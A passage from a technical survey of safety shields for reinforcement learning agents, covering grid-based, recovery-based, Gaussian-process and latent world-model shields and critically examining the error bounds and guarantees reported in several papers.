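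A test with no violations puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation in the simulator, but it does not detect errors in the simulator's equations. The programs that built and tested the shield used the same equations, so any error in them affects both. For example, in the model, a ball that falls from 7 metres without a hit keeps at least 85% of its speed when it bounces, so it rises to at least 5.1 metres, where the agent can hit it again. If the real ball keeps only 75%, it rises to 3.9 metres, which is out of reach. A shield that depends on the later hit would then fail in reality, even if no simulated run contained a violation.

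The designer could run the test on the real system instead. The bound would then apply to that system under the test conditions, but 30,000 runs of 120 seconds would take 42 days and expose the system to every failure the shield allowed.

### Coordinates that fit the motion

Rectangular grids are poorly suited to systems that move along curves. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. On a coarse grid, every cell has some state that leads to a cell closer to the obstacle. These steps chain together, so solving the game rules out every cell, although no real path leads to a collision. If the designer describes the point by its angle and its distance from the centre, the problem disappears because the distance never changes.

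For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues replace height with mechanical energy, which for a ball of mass 1 is

E = 9.81·p + v²/2

where p is the height and v the velocity. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air and changes only when it bounces or the agent hits it. With this change, 650 cells were enough instead of 520,000, and the computing time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The choice of the second coordinate also matters. Energy and height together determine the ball's speed but not its direction, and a grid over these two quantities left no safe cells at all.

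A satellite model with several obstacles needed 27,300 cells instead of 176,400, and 10 seconds instead of 161. The researchers knew of no useful conserved quantity for a cart that balances a pole, so they ran the game for only three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the rough boundary between safe and unsafe states, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400, whereas the largest gain came where the designer knew enough physics to choose good coordinates.

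Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield remains safe when translated back to the original coordinates if the graph contains all real transitions. Their program finds transitions by sampling, so it may miss some. They chose the grid sizes by eye to make the shields look similar, so the savings are approximate. The simpler grids did not reduce the agents' performance. Agents that trained in the original coordinates needed an average of 36.6 hits under the new shield, 37.6 under the old one and 39.9 without a shield.

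### An automatic tool

The original method required sampling code written by hand for each system. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for any model written in UPPAAL. The tool also handles agents that act at irregular intervals and lets the designer choose a different cell width for each dimension.

The designer still makes choices that affect safety. The designer can leave variables out of the grid, and the tool then keeps them at their initial values during sampling, which can make the shield unsafe if one of them matters. The designer must also set bounds for the grid and decide what happens if a simulation leaves them. By default, the tool stops with an error, but the designer can instead classify everything outside the bounds as unsafe, or as safe, which makes the shield more permissive.

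A shield with a million cells may not fit in the memory of a small onboard computer. The tool therefore includes an algorithm that merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger boxes and stores the boxes as a decision tree. Merging doesn't change any of the shield's decisions.

| System | Cells | Time to compute shield | Boxes after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
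| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

In the random walk, an agent must cover a certain distance before time runs out, choosing between fast steps with a higher penalty and slow steps with a lower one. Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield in 10,000 runs and found no violations. At 99% confidence, this rules out violation rates above 0.053%, or about 1 in 1,900.

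Automation weakened one part of the method. The tool cannot identify every source of randomness in a model, so it now draws the random quantities at random, instead of using evenly spaced or worst-case values, and repeats each simulation a set number of times. For the random walk, it used 16 points per cell and 20 repetitions, or 320 simulations per action. There is a 73% chance that 320 simulations miss an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

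The worst-case game then either ignores a rare accident or treats it as certain, depending on whether it occurred in the sample. For the robot beside the pit, 320 simulations of a fast move would almost certainly include a slip, so the shield would block the move whether its risk was 3% or 8%. A slow move with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would appear harmless in about 97% of cells and be blocked in the rest. To permit a risk of up to 5%, the designer needs a model that keeps the probabilities, such as an interval MDP or the model estimated during training by the group's later adaptive shields (Brorholt and colleagues).

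## Learned continuous dynamics and a backup controller

A shield that covers every state or cell in advance becomes too large when a system has many dimensions. A shield can instead check only the action the agent is about to take. Before each step, it predicts whether a backup controller, a simple policy for returning the system to safety, could still do so after that action. The shield allows the action if it could, and otherwise uses the backup controller while it can still succeed.

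Suppose the robot drives towards the pit at 1 metre per second and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to keep its speed. The backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which stops the robot in 25 centimetres. At its current speed, the robot travels 10 centimetres per step. At 50 centimetres from the edge, the shield lets the robot keep its speed for another step because 40 centimetres would remain, which is enough to stop. At 30 centimetres only 20 would remain, so the shield brakes at once and the robot stops 5 centimetres from the edge.

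### From known dynamics to random disturbances

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed this method for systems with known, deterministic dynamics. In its backup controller, a recovery policy brings the system to rest and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. The invariant set consists of the states from which the equilibrium policy keeps the system safe forever. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the system from that state into the invariant set within a fixed number of steps, without entering an unsafe state.

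If the system starts in the invariant set, it stays safe forever. At every step, the shield either takes an action that leads to another recoverable state or continues a recovery that it has already checked by simulation. The recovery policy therefore needs no proof of its own and can even be a neural network.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. An agent trained on 200-step runs was safe in runs of that length, but its safety rate fell to almost zero in 1,000-step runs. With the shield, the rate stayed at 100%. Without the recovery policy, the shielded cart hardly moved because it could not leave the invariant set.

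When random disturbances such as gusts of wind affect the system, a single simulation no longer settles whether a state is recoverable. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore simulate the backup controller N times and fit a box around the simulated states at each step. The state is recoverable if all the boxes are safe and the last one lies in the invariant set. They require

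N ≥ ( n · ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ) ) / ε²

where n is the number of state dimensions and e is about 2.718. With confidence 1 − δ, a box then contains the real state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For a recovery of T steps, the errors of the T + 1 boxes add up. With four dimensions and both ε and δ at 1%, the formula gives about 605,000 simulations.

That number is too low for this proof, which takes the VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of the class of boxes to be n. The correct value is 2n because a box has two sides per dimension, and using it roughly doubles the number of simulations. But a more direct argument bounds the error at each side separately and needs only (2n/ε) · ln(2n/δ) simulations, or about 5,300.

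The guarantee covers one step at a time. If the current state is recoverable with the required probability, the next one is too, except with a probability of at most 2(T + 1)δ. Each further step adds another chance of error. Li and Bastani also allow disturbances of any size, so each step carries some chance of a disturbance that no controller can correct. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per step would cause a violation in about 63% of runs of 10,000 steps. They conclude that no guarantee for an unlimited run is possible under their assumptions.

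In their experiments, Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations from one starting state and reused the boxes for all other states. They acknowledge that this shortcut breaks the guarantee, but the shielded systems stayed safe in all their tests.

### Predicting motion with a Gaussian process

Both methods need the equations of motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns the dynamics from data. It models the change in each state dimension over one step with a separate Gaussian process (GP), which is a probability distribution over functions.

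The designer first chooses a prior, which describes the function before any data arrive. Goodall and Belardinelli's prior expects no change anywhere and uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs x and x′ are related:

k(x, x′) = α² · exp( −½ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / lᵢ² )

The inputs combine state and action. The number α is the standard deviation of the prior, and the length scale lᵢ is the distance over which values remain similar in dimension i. After the program has observed changes y, its prediction for a new input is a normal distribution with

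mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = α² − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The matrix K contains the kernel values between all observed inputs, and k* contains those between the new input and the observed ones. The noise variance is σ², and I is the identity matrix. With a single noiseless observation, the predicted change one length scale away is 61% of the observed change, with a standard deviation of 0.8α. Three length scales away, the predicted change is 1% of the observed change, and the standard deviation is back to α.

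To test an action, the program predicts one step with that action and the following steps with the backup controller. Each prediction is uncertain, so the next step starts from a distribution of states. A nonlinear function turns a normal distribution into a non-normal one, so the program approximates the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This is called moment matching. Because the backup controller is linear, the program can calculate the mean and covariance by formula, without sampling.

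The uncertainty at each step becomes an ellipsoid around the predicted state:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z²

Here μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, and z sets the size of the ellipsoid. The shield permits the agent's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one also lies in the invariant set. If the robot's predicted stopping point has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and z is 3.7, the shield brakes about 7 centimetres earlier than it would with an exact model.

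### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Goodall and Belardinelli give each step a permitted risk. Under their theorem, a run that starts in the invariant set is safe throughout with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of the permitted risks. A permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a bound of 98% for 200 steps and 90% for 1,000.

The theorem can cover a run of unlimited length if the permitted risk shrinks quickly enough from step to step. Lowering the risk only requires increasing z, whereas a sampling method would need more and more simulations. However, the model must then be accurate about increasingly rare events.

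The theorem assumes that the disturbances are bounded and that the backup controller keeps the system in the invariant set under all of them. The dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps such as a bounce. The GP must also be well calibrated, meaning that with probability 1 − δ, its errors stay within a fixed multiple β of its predicted uncertainty. The true distributions must be close enough to normal for moment matching to work.

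Even under these assumptions, the stated probability is too optimistic. The proof applies the permitted risk to each ellipsoid separately, although the errors add up along the path. The program also takes z from the one-dimensional normal distribution. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with a z of 3.7 leaves out about 0.8% of the distribution, not 0.01%. For 20 ellipsoids to leave out at most 0.01% in total, z would have to be about 5.5.

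Goodall and Belardinelli checked the normality assumption with 5,000 samples per step. The cart-pole samples passed at most of the steps, but the samples in the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed at every step from 12 to 20. The samples came from the GP, so this check can reveal errors in moment matching but not differences between the GP and the real system.

### Results and computing cost

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with model predictive shielding, which used the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits violations on average but does not block actions. The table shows results for five of the ten tasks at the end of training, averaged over five training runs.

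| Task | Reward, GP shield | Reward, exact-model shield | Reward, CPO | Safety rate, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart-pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Central obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 8.6 | 92.4% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

Both shields had a 100% safety rate in all ten tasks. Among the methods that achieved this rate, the GP shield earned the highest or joint highest reward in seven tasks. However, it allowed violations early in training, before the GP was well calibrated, and the method has no test for when this phase is over.

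The result for the hopping robot, which has 11 state dimensions, provides little information about the learned model. The invariant set was so small that the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable, and it overrode the agent at every step. The reward of 1,000 is what the robot receives for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

The GP method took 1.7 seconds to check an action for the cart-pole with a recovery horizon of 20 steps, and 6.5 seconds with 100. Sampling 5,000 paths from the GP took 36 and 116 seconds, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 paths at 99% confidence. (Goodall and Belardinelli give this number for 1 in 100,000, but that would take about 460,000.) The GP method is much faster than sampling, but by these timings still too slow for a real cart-pole, which needs many decisions per second. The computation time of an exact GP also grows with the cube of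 the number of observations. Goodall and Belardinelli used 1,000 by default and offer approximations for larger data sets.

### How the guarantee can fail

A badly chosen prior can give the model low uncertainty where its predictions are wrong. Suppose the floor has an icy patch 2 centimetres wide, and the GP's length scale is 50 centimetres. If the robot has braked many times on both sides of the patch but never on it, the GP predicts with little uncertainty that the brakes will work there. Calibration theory supplies a value for β, but the designer would have to know a bound on how irregular the true function is. The program uses z instead of calculating β, so the ellipsoids are too small if β is larger than z.

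Far from the data, the GP returns to its prior. This increases the uncertainty, but Goodall and Belardinelli's prior also predicts that the state will not change. Suppose the robot has only driven at up to 1 metre per second, or 10 centimetres per step, and α is 5 centimetres. At 3 metres per second it moves 30 centimetres per step. If this speed is many length scales from the data, the GP predicts that the robot will stand still, with a margin of 18.5 centimetres at a z of 3.7. The real position lies outside the ellipsoid, so the shield may permit a step into the pit. Using rough equations of motion as the prior mean would reduce this danger, because the GP would only have to learn the deviations from them.

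The guarantee also fails if the designer verified the backup controller on the wrong dynamics. Suppose the designer's equations describe a level floor, where a stopped robot stays still. If the real floor slopes towards the pit, the robot may stop and then slide in. Even if the GP predicts the braking perfectly, the check won't catch this, because it ends when the robot reaches the invariant set and relies on the designer's proof from then on.

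The experiments do not test this case, because Goodall and Belardinelli calculated the backup controllers and invariant sets from the environments' true dynamics and used the GP to learn only the motion in between. For the hopping robot, they required 256 simulations to confirm each candidate for the invariant set. Even if none of those simulations fails, the failure rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

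### Learning the backup controller as well

*RECREG* (2026), a later paper by Goodall and Belardinelli, removes the need for a ready-made backup controller. It also extends recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties, which are those a finite automaton can monitor. One example is the rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

RECREG trains two policies at once. The task policy learns to earn reward, while the backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever violating the property. The shield permits an action if the risk of a violation after taking it and then following the backup policy is below the limit for that step. RECREG can calculate this risk from exact transition probabilities, estimate it from observed frequencies, or learn it directly without a model. The task policy assigns rejected actions a value of zero, so it learns to prefer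 permitted ones.

The main theory covers environments with finitely many states. Its safety theorem bounds the total risk by ε if the backup policy's initial risk is below ε and the limits for all steps add up to at most ε, but the proof omits the backup policy's risk before the agent's first permitted action. If even the safest first move has a 4% risk and the agent's later actions add another 5%, the total is about 9%. A designer should therefore add the backup policy's initial risk to the sum of the limits.

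Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a shield built from estimated frequencies is safe with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of tries grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the horizon and ε′ the permitted model error. They assume that every excessive risk shows up within H steps. For the ten tiles beside the pit, suppose the designer spreads a 5% limit evenly over ten steps and reserves half of it for model error. The robot would then have to try each move on each tile more than 100 million times for 95% confidence.

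Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the task policy converges to the best one that the step limits allow. When RECREG has to learn the risks, convergence requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that the shield blocks. The same conflict arises in dynamic shielding with learned automata.

In tests on small environments such as grid worlds and Pac-Man, the learned versions met the safety limit in almost all cases. Most failures occurred in the larger environments. In all four tasks, RECREG with exact probabilities earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield that also makes the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states. In a grid world with bombs, for example, RECREG earned 26.3 and ProbShield 19.0. In a data-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96% but within the measurement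 error.

To make the shield less strict, Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each action. The safety theorem does not cover this rule. If chance leads the agent either to certain disaster or to a safe state, the agent still has its full budget in the safe state, even though the risk of disaster has already used it up.

For camera images, RECREG predicts risks with a neural world model. In the submarine game Seaquest, it earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate. The risk limit was 1% per step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the risk of a whole episode.

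## Bounding the difference between a learned model and the real system

A safety proof about a model can carry over to the real system in two ways. The first is containment, where the model includes everything the real system can do, so the real system can be no worse than the model's worst case. Dynamic shielding with learned automata and the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues both rely on containment. The second is bounded error, where the model's predictions differ from reality by at most a known amount, and the designer adds a matching margin to the computed risk before comparing it with the limit.

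Bounding the error seems the natural choice for a neural network, which usually outputs a single probability for each next state rather than a range. But even small errors at each step can add up to a large margin.

### How errors add up over the horizon

Suppose that for every state and action, the predicted distribution of next states is within a total variation distance η of the real one. No event's probability is then off by more than η. Let e(h) be the largest possible difference between the real and the computed risk over h steps. The risk of an action is the average risk of the next states, which is Σ P·r in reality and Σ P̂·r̂ in the model. These averages differ by at most

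|Σ (P − P̂)·r̂| + Σ P·|r − r̂| ≤ η + e(h − 1)

The term with P − P̂ comes from wrong probabilities in the next step. It is at most η because every risk lies between 0 and 1. The other term comes from errors in the remaining h − 1 steps. Picking the safest action adds nothing, because if every action's risk is off by at most some amount, so is the smallest one. With no steps left the error is zero, so

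e(h) ≤ h·η

If η is 0.001 and the shield looks 100 steps ahead, the margin is 10 percentage points. With a 5% limit, the shield would block every action, because it could permit only those with a computed risk of −5% or lower. Reducing the margin to one percentage point requires an η of 0.0001. This takes about 415 million tries of each action in each state, according to Hoeffding's formula at the confidence level used for the 100-transition site, even if every action has only two outcomes.

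The bound is close to the true error in some cases. Suppose slow moves never slip in the model but slip once in 1,000 tries in the real system. The computed risk of a slip in 100 slow moves is zero, and the real risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

Without a horizon, the same robot would be certain to fall eventually, but the computed risk would still be zero. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) traces such failures to models that treat a state from which an event is possible like one from which it is impossible. A small error per step therefore does not bound the risk of an unlimited run without further assumptions.

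### When a smaller margin is enough

If the model and the real system run side by side with suitably linked random draws, they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − η, so they differ at some point within h steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − η)^h. In the example this bound is also 9.5%, so no bound that uses only η and h can be smaller. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound for expected rewards that is also as small as possible and grows less than proportionally with the transition error.

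Error bounds for rewards often grow faster with the horizon than error bounds for risk. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound for rewards that grows with the square of the effective horizon, because one wrong step can affect all the rewards that follow. The error in a risk grows only linearly, because an accident counts once.

A designer who knows more about the system can reduce the margin further. In the derivation, wrong probabilities add at most η times the difference in risk between the most and least dangerous next states to the margin at each step. If 97 of the 100 steps cross open floor where all next states are almost equally safe, those steps add almost nothing, and the margin falls from 10 points to about 0.3.

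If the designer has an error bound for every state and action, a program can account for the error automatically by computing the worst-case risk over all distributions within those bounds. These distributions form a robust MDP that contains the real system. The worst-case risk exceeds the risk computed from the learned model by at most h·η, and often by much less. Containment is then better than adding a margin, which is useful mainly when the designer knows only the model's average error.

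For continuous-time systems, *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) derives general bounds that approach 1 exponentially fast as the deadline gets later, although the true differences are usually much smaller. Tighter bounds hold if the transition probabilities agree exactly and only the event rates differ.

A small average one-step error can be enough if the average is taken over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits in the real environment. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that errors then add up linearly. The note suggests that learned models predict badly over long periods because their one-step errors do not meet this condition, not because errors accumulate.

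Total variation distance can also be large when a model of continuous states is only slightly wrong. If the model predicts that the robot stops exactly 20 centimetres from the pit and the robot really stops at 20.1, the distance is 1, its maximum. Dividing the positions into a finite number of states avoids this if both positions fall into the same state.

### A discrete model learned with an autoencoder

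*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes how to learn a discrete model of this kind and estimate its average error. The method starts by running a policy already trained by reinforcement learning to collect data.

Their model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. An encoder turns each continuous state into a short string of bits, the latent state. A decoder reconstructs the original states, actions and rewards. Another component predicts the probability of each next latent state. Training penalises poor reconstructions and predictions that differ from the latent state the encoder produces from the real next state.

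Training also produces a distilled policy, which imitates the original but chooses actions from the latent state alone. Some bits of the latent state are reserved for safety labels such as "fallen", so no latent state can represent both a fallen robot and an upright one.

The encoder can make prediction trivial by giving every state the same bits. In the cart-pole task, the encoder used only two latent states when trained on uniformly sampled data. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by rewarding varied use of the latent states early in training and by more often sampling transitions from rarely used states.

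### Bisimulation distance

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and each action takes both to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. No sequence of actions and observations can distinguish them, so merging them doesn't change the system's observable behavior. Bisimilarity is too strict for a learned model, because tiles with slip probabilities of 3% and 3.01% are not bisimilar.

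Bisimulation distance measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. It is the largest difference between the two states' values over all properties in a chosen family, which includes the probability of reaching a given set of states. Bisimilar states have distance 0, and states with different labels have distance 1.

The values are discounted, so an event t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If a policy always moves fast on two tiles that differ only in their slip probabilities, 3% and 8%, the distance between the tiles is 0.05γ, or about 5% when γ is 0.99.

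Nobody can calculate these distances directly in an unknown environment, so Delgrange and colleagues bound them with the transition loss L. This is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent state, averaged over the states and actions that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. They call the loss local because it covers only these states and actions. A global loss, which covers all states and actions, is rarely feasible to measure.

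Over the same visited states, the average bisimulation distance between a real state and its latent state is at most

γL / (1 − γ)

The same expression bounds the average error in the discounted probability of reaching a target, and of reaching it without first entering an unsafe state. Adding a discount at each step to the earlier derivation gives e ≤ γ(L + e). The derivation holds for averages because a policy's long-run distribution of visited states stays the same from one step to the next. At a γ of 0.99, the bound is 99 times the loss L, so a margin of five percentage points requires an L of about 0.0005.

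### Estimating the loss from runs

In a continuous environment, the agent practically never visits exactly the same state twice. It therefore sees one outcome per state and cannot compare two distributions. Delgrange and colleagues instead record, for every step, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually followed. The expected value of this quantity is at least L. Their PAC guarantee states that with confidence 1 − δ, its average over T steps is within ε of the expected value if

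T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

For their settings, an ε of 0.01 and 99.5% confidence, the formula gives about 33,400 steps. But the bound also multiplies the sampling error by 99, so reducing that contribution to one percentage point would take about 330 million steps. The formula also assumes that steps are independent draws, but neighbouring steps in a run are usually similar.

A larger problem is that the estimate counts ordinary randomness as error. Suppose the model has the correct slip probability of 8% for a fast move. The true loss is zero, but the estimate is 1 − (0.92² + 0.08²), or 0.147, which gives a bound of about 14.6 on a difference that cannot exceed 1. More data would not remove this error. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the predictions can inflate the estimate. A designer with a simulator could avoid this by restarting the simulator many times from the same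 state and comparing the distributions directly, but this takes many more samples.

### What the experiments measured

Delgrange and colleagues tested five standard control tasks with latent models of 512 to 65,536 states. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and most of the estimated transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. With a γ of 0.99, these losses give bounds of about 20 to 59 on a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the bounds provide no information about safety.

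Delgrange and colleagues write that the losses themselves bound the average distance and the difference in values. By their formula, this holds only if the discount factor γ is at most 0.5. At γ = 0.5, an accident five steps ahead counts about 3% as much as an immediate one.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, changed the training objective to include the transition loss itself instead of the substitute that the 2021 method minimised. The new method avoided the collapse to a few latent states and distilled policies up to ten times faster. The table shows its results for the best distilled policy in each task, with the bound computed for γ = 0.99.

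| Task | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Bound on error in probability | Computed discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.2% |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0% |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.2% |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 3.5% |

All five bounds are far above 1, so the failure probabilities describe the latent models and guarantee nothing about the real tasks. Discounting also lowers these probabilities. If every failure of the lunar lander happened after exactly 100 steps, a discounted probability of 7% would correspond to an undiscounted one of about 19%.

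The models may still be much better than these bounds suggest, but direct measurements by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* are not reassuring. The researchers divided a grid world into rooms with moving adversaries. For each of four directions, they trained a policy to leave a room that way and learned its latent model at the same time. They then used the models' success probabilities to plan routes between rooms.

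The estimated transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78, and the predictions were too optimistic in all five settings. With nine rooms and three lives, the predicted discounted probability of success was 43%, but the observed value in test runs was 1%. Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones, which these figures do not support. The plan still reached its goal in 70% of those runs, so a model can be accurate enough to choose a route but far too inaccurate to certify its safety.

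The same work also gives a bound for the starting state rather than an average over visited states. This bound multiplies the loss by the average episode length and by 1/(1 − γ). For episodes of 200 steps and a γ of 0.99, the factor is 20,000, so a margin of five percentage points requires a loss of at most 0.0000025.

### Actions that the policy rarely took

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez designed their 2021 method to verify a finished policy, and its guarantees apply only to the distilled policy. A shield also has to judge other actions, including some that this policy never took.

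If the loss is L and an action in a given state makes up a fraction w of the data, the error there can be as large as L/w. For example, if the loss is only 0.001 and fast moves on one tile account for 1 in 1,000 steps, the prediction for those moves could be completely wrong. If the policy never moved fast there, the prediction would not affect the loss. A careful policy therefore makes the model look accurate partly by avoiding the situations where the model's errors would matter most.

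Installing the shield also changes the policy. When the shield replaces an action, the agent reaches states it might not otherwise have visited, so a loss measured without the shield no longer reflects the model's error on the states the agent encounters. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the error bound with an extra term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data.

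Delgrange and colleagues point out that combining separately trained policies for the rooms of the grid world changes the states in which the agent enters each room, and that in the worst case the training losses become unrelated to the losses in operation. They restore a bound by requiring training to cover the states that occur in operation. If the possible entry states are also the same in training and operation, the bound includes the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and only 100 states, this factor is about 13,800.

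*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the error bound to new policies that stay close to the old one. Each action's probability must grow by a factor of less than 1/γ, and the new policy can't take actions that the old policy never took. At a γ of 0.99, an action's probability can rise from 10% to just over 10.1%. The agent can still change a great deal over many updates, because it collects new data after each one. A shield that suddenly raises the probability of braking from 10% to 100% far exceeds this limit.

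*Deep SPI* illustrates the danger with a region that the old policy rarely enters. The learned model predicts a reward of 20 there, but every real reward is negative. The error barely affects the average loss, yet a policy optimised in the model goes straight to the region. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, the paper's algorithm earned higher overall scores than two comparison methods. It also learned more accurate transition models than the one comparison method that trained a model. The tests did not measure safety violations.

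*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the same weakness as a safety problem. In its example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut, which its model predicts to be safe because the data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange calls current error estimates conservative and often static, and proposes certificates that change with the data and mark such routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and gives no algorithm for producing them.

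For now, a designer can measure the error with a policy that tries every action in every relevant state, preferably in a simulator. Each state-action pair then needs enough data of its own, so the method loses much of its advantage over interval models.

### States that the model merges

An encoder that gives dry and icy tiles the same latent state averages their risks, as wrong merges do in automata learning, and this error remains even if the agent tries everything. If a fast move slips 1% of the time on dry tiles and 30% on icy ones, and 90% of the fast moves in the data happen on dry tiles, the estimated slip probability approaches 3.9%. A shield with a 5% limit then permits fast moves on ice.

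More data only make this estimate more precise. The confidence interval for the merged state narrows around 3.9% and eventually excludes both real probabilities, so containment fails as well. The sampled transition loss does not reveal the problem either, because it approaches 0.075 both on this mixed floor and on a uniform floor where every tile slips 3.9% of the time. The true loss is 0.052 on the mixed floor and would be zero on the uniform one.

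Reserving bits for labels separates robots that have fallen from those that have not, but it does not prevent this merge, because both kinds of tile are labeled "not fallen" until the robot moves.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez bound the difference between two merged states. Their bound is γL/(1 − γ) times the sum of 1/f for the two states, where f is how often the policy visits each one. If the policy spends 1 in 10,000 steps in one of them, that sum is over 10,000. In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability zero, so the bound is undefined. *Deep SPI* replaces it with a guarantee that covers most visited states, but only for policies close to the one that collected the data.

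The data policy can also cause a bad merge. *Deep SPI* demonstrates this with a maze that has two similar corridors. Moving right at the end of either corridor brings the same reward, but moving up brings a large reward in one and a severe penalty in the other. When the agent almost always moves right, the two end cells have nearly the same value, so training does little to separate them. A standard algorithm merged them and reached a return of about 4.8. Delgrange and colleagues trained the model and policy together under their limit on policy changes, which kept the cells separate and raised the return to about 8.

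To fix a merged state, the designer has to split it, which is possible only if the observations distinguish the cases it combines. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish ice from dry floor, the designer has to assign the slip probability of ice to every tile that might be icy.

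## Looking ahead in a learned latent world model

A shield can use a neural world model to simulate possible futures before each action, instead of computing a risk for every latent state in advance. It runs the model forward several times from the current situation and overrides the agent if too many of the simulated futures contain a violation. This works with camera images and doesn't require a list of states.

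### Training the model and its safety predictor

Latent shielding, the method of *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, relies on a recurrent state-space model, the design used by the Dreamer family of agents. The model's latent state has two parts. One is a memory, which a neural network updates from the previous latent state and action. The other is random and represents what the memory doesn't determine, such as whether the robot's last move slipped.

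Two networks each compute a probability distribution for the random part. The encoder uses the memory and the current image, while the predictor uses only the memory. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero only if they are equal. The predictor thus learns to forecast what the encoder would produce from an image the camera has not yet taken. A decoder reconstructs the image, and another network predicts the reward, so the latent state has to retain information about both.

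After training, the program can leave out the encoder and feed each prediction back into the model. It can then simulate many different futures from a single camera image, because it draws the random part anew at every step.

The designer adds a network that classifies each latent state in these futures as safe or unsafe. The network learns from labels that the environment supplies at every real step, so the designer has to be able to detect a violation when it happens but doesn't need to know what causes it.

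### Latent shielding

For each proposed action, the latent shield simulates a fixed number of futures. Each starts with that action and continues with actions from the agent's policy, with a little noise added to vary the futures. If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tests the other actions until it finds one that passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

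Earlier probabilistic shields calculate risk differently, as if the agent will act as safely as possible after the next action. Suppose the robot's policy is to move fast over all ten tiles, and each fast move has a 1% chance of slipping, which gives a total risk of 9.6%. A latent shield that looks ten steps ahead with a 5% limit should block the first fast move, while a shield that calculates risk as if the robot will move carefully afterwards would permit it.

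The experiments used a grid world with camera-like images and a car that must stop close to a cliff edge. The shield looked two steps ahead in the grid world and six in the car task. It simulated 10 or 20 futures per check, with a final threshold of about 15%. With ten futures, the shield intervenes if at least two contain a violation, so an action with a 30% risk under the model still passes about 15% of checks.

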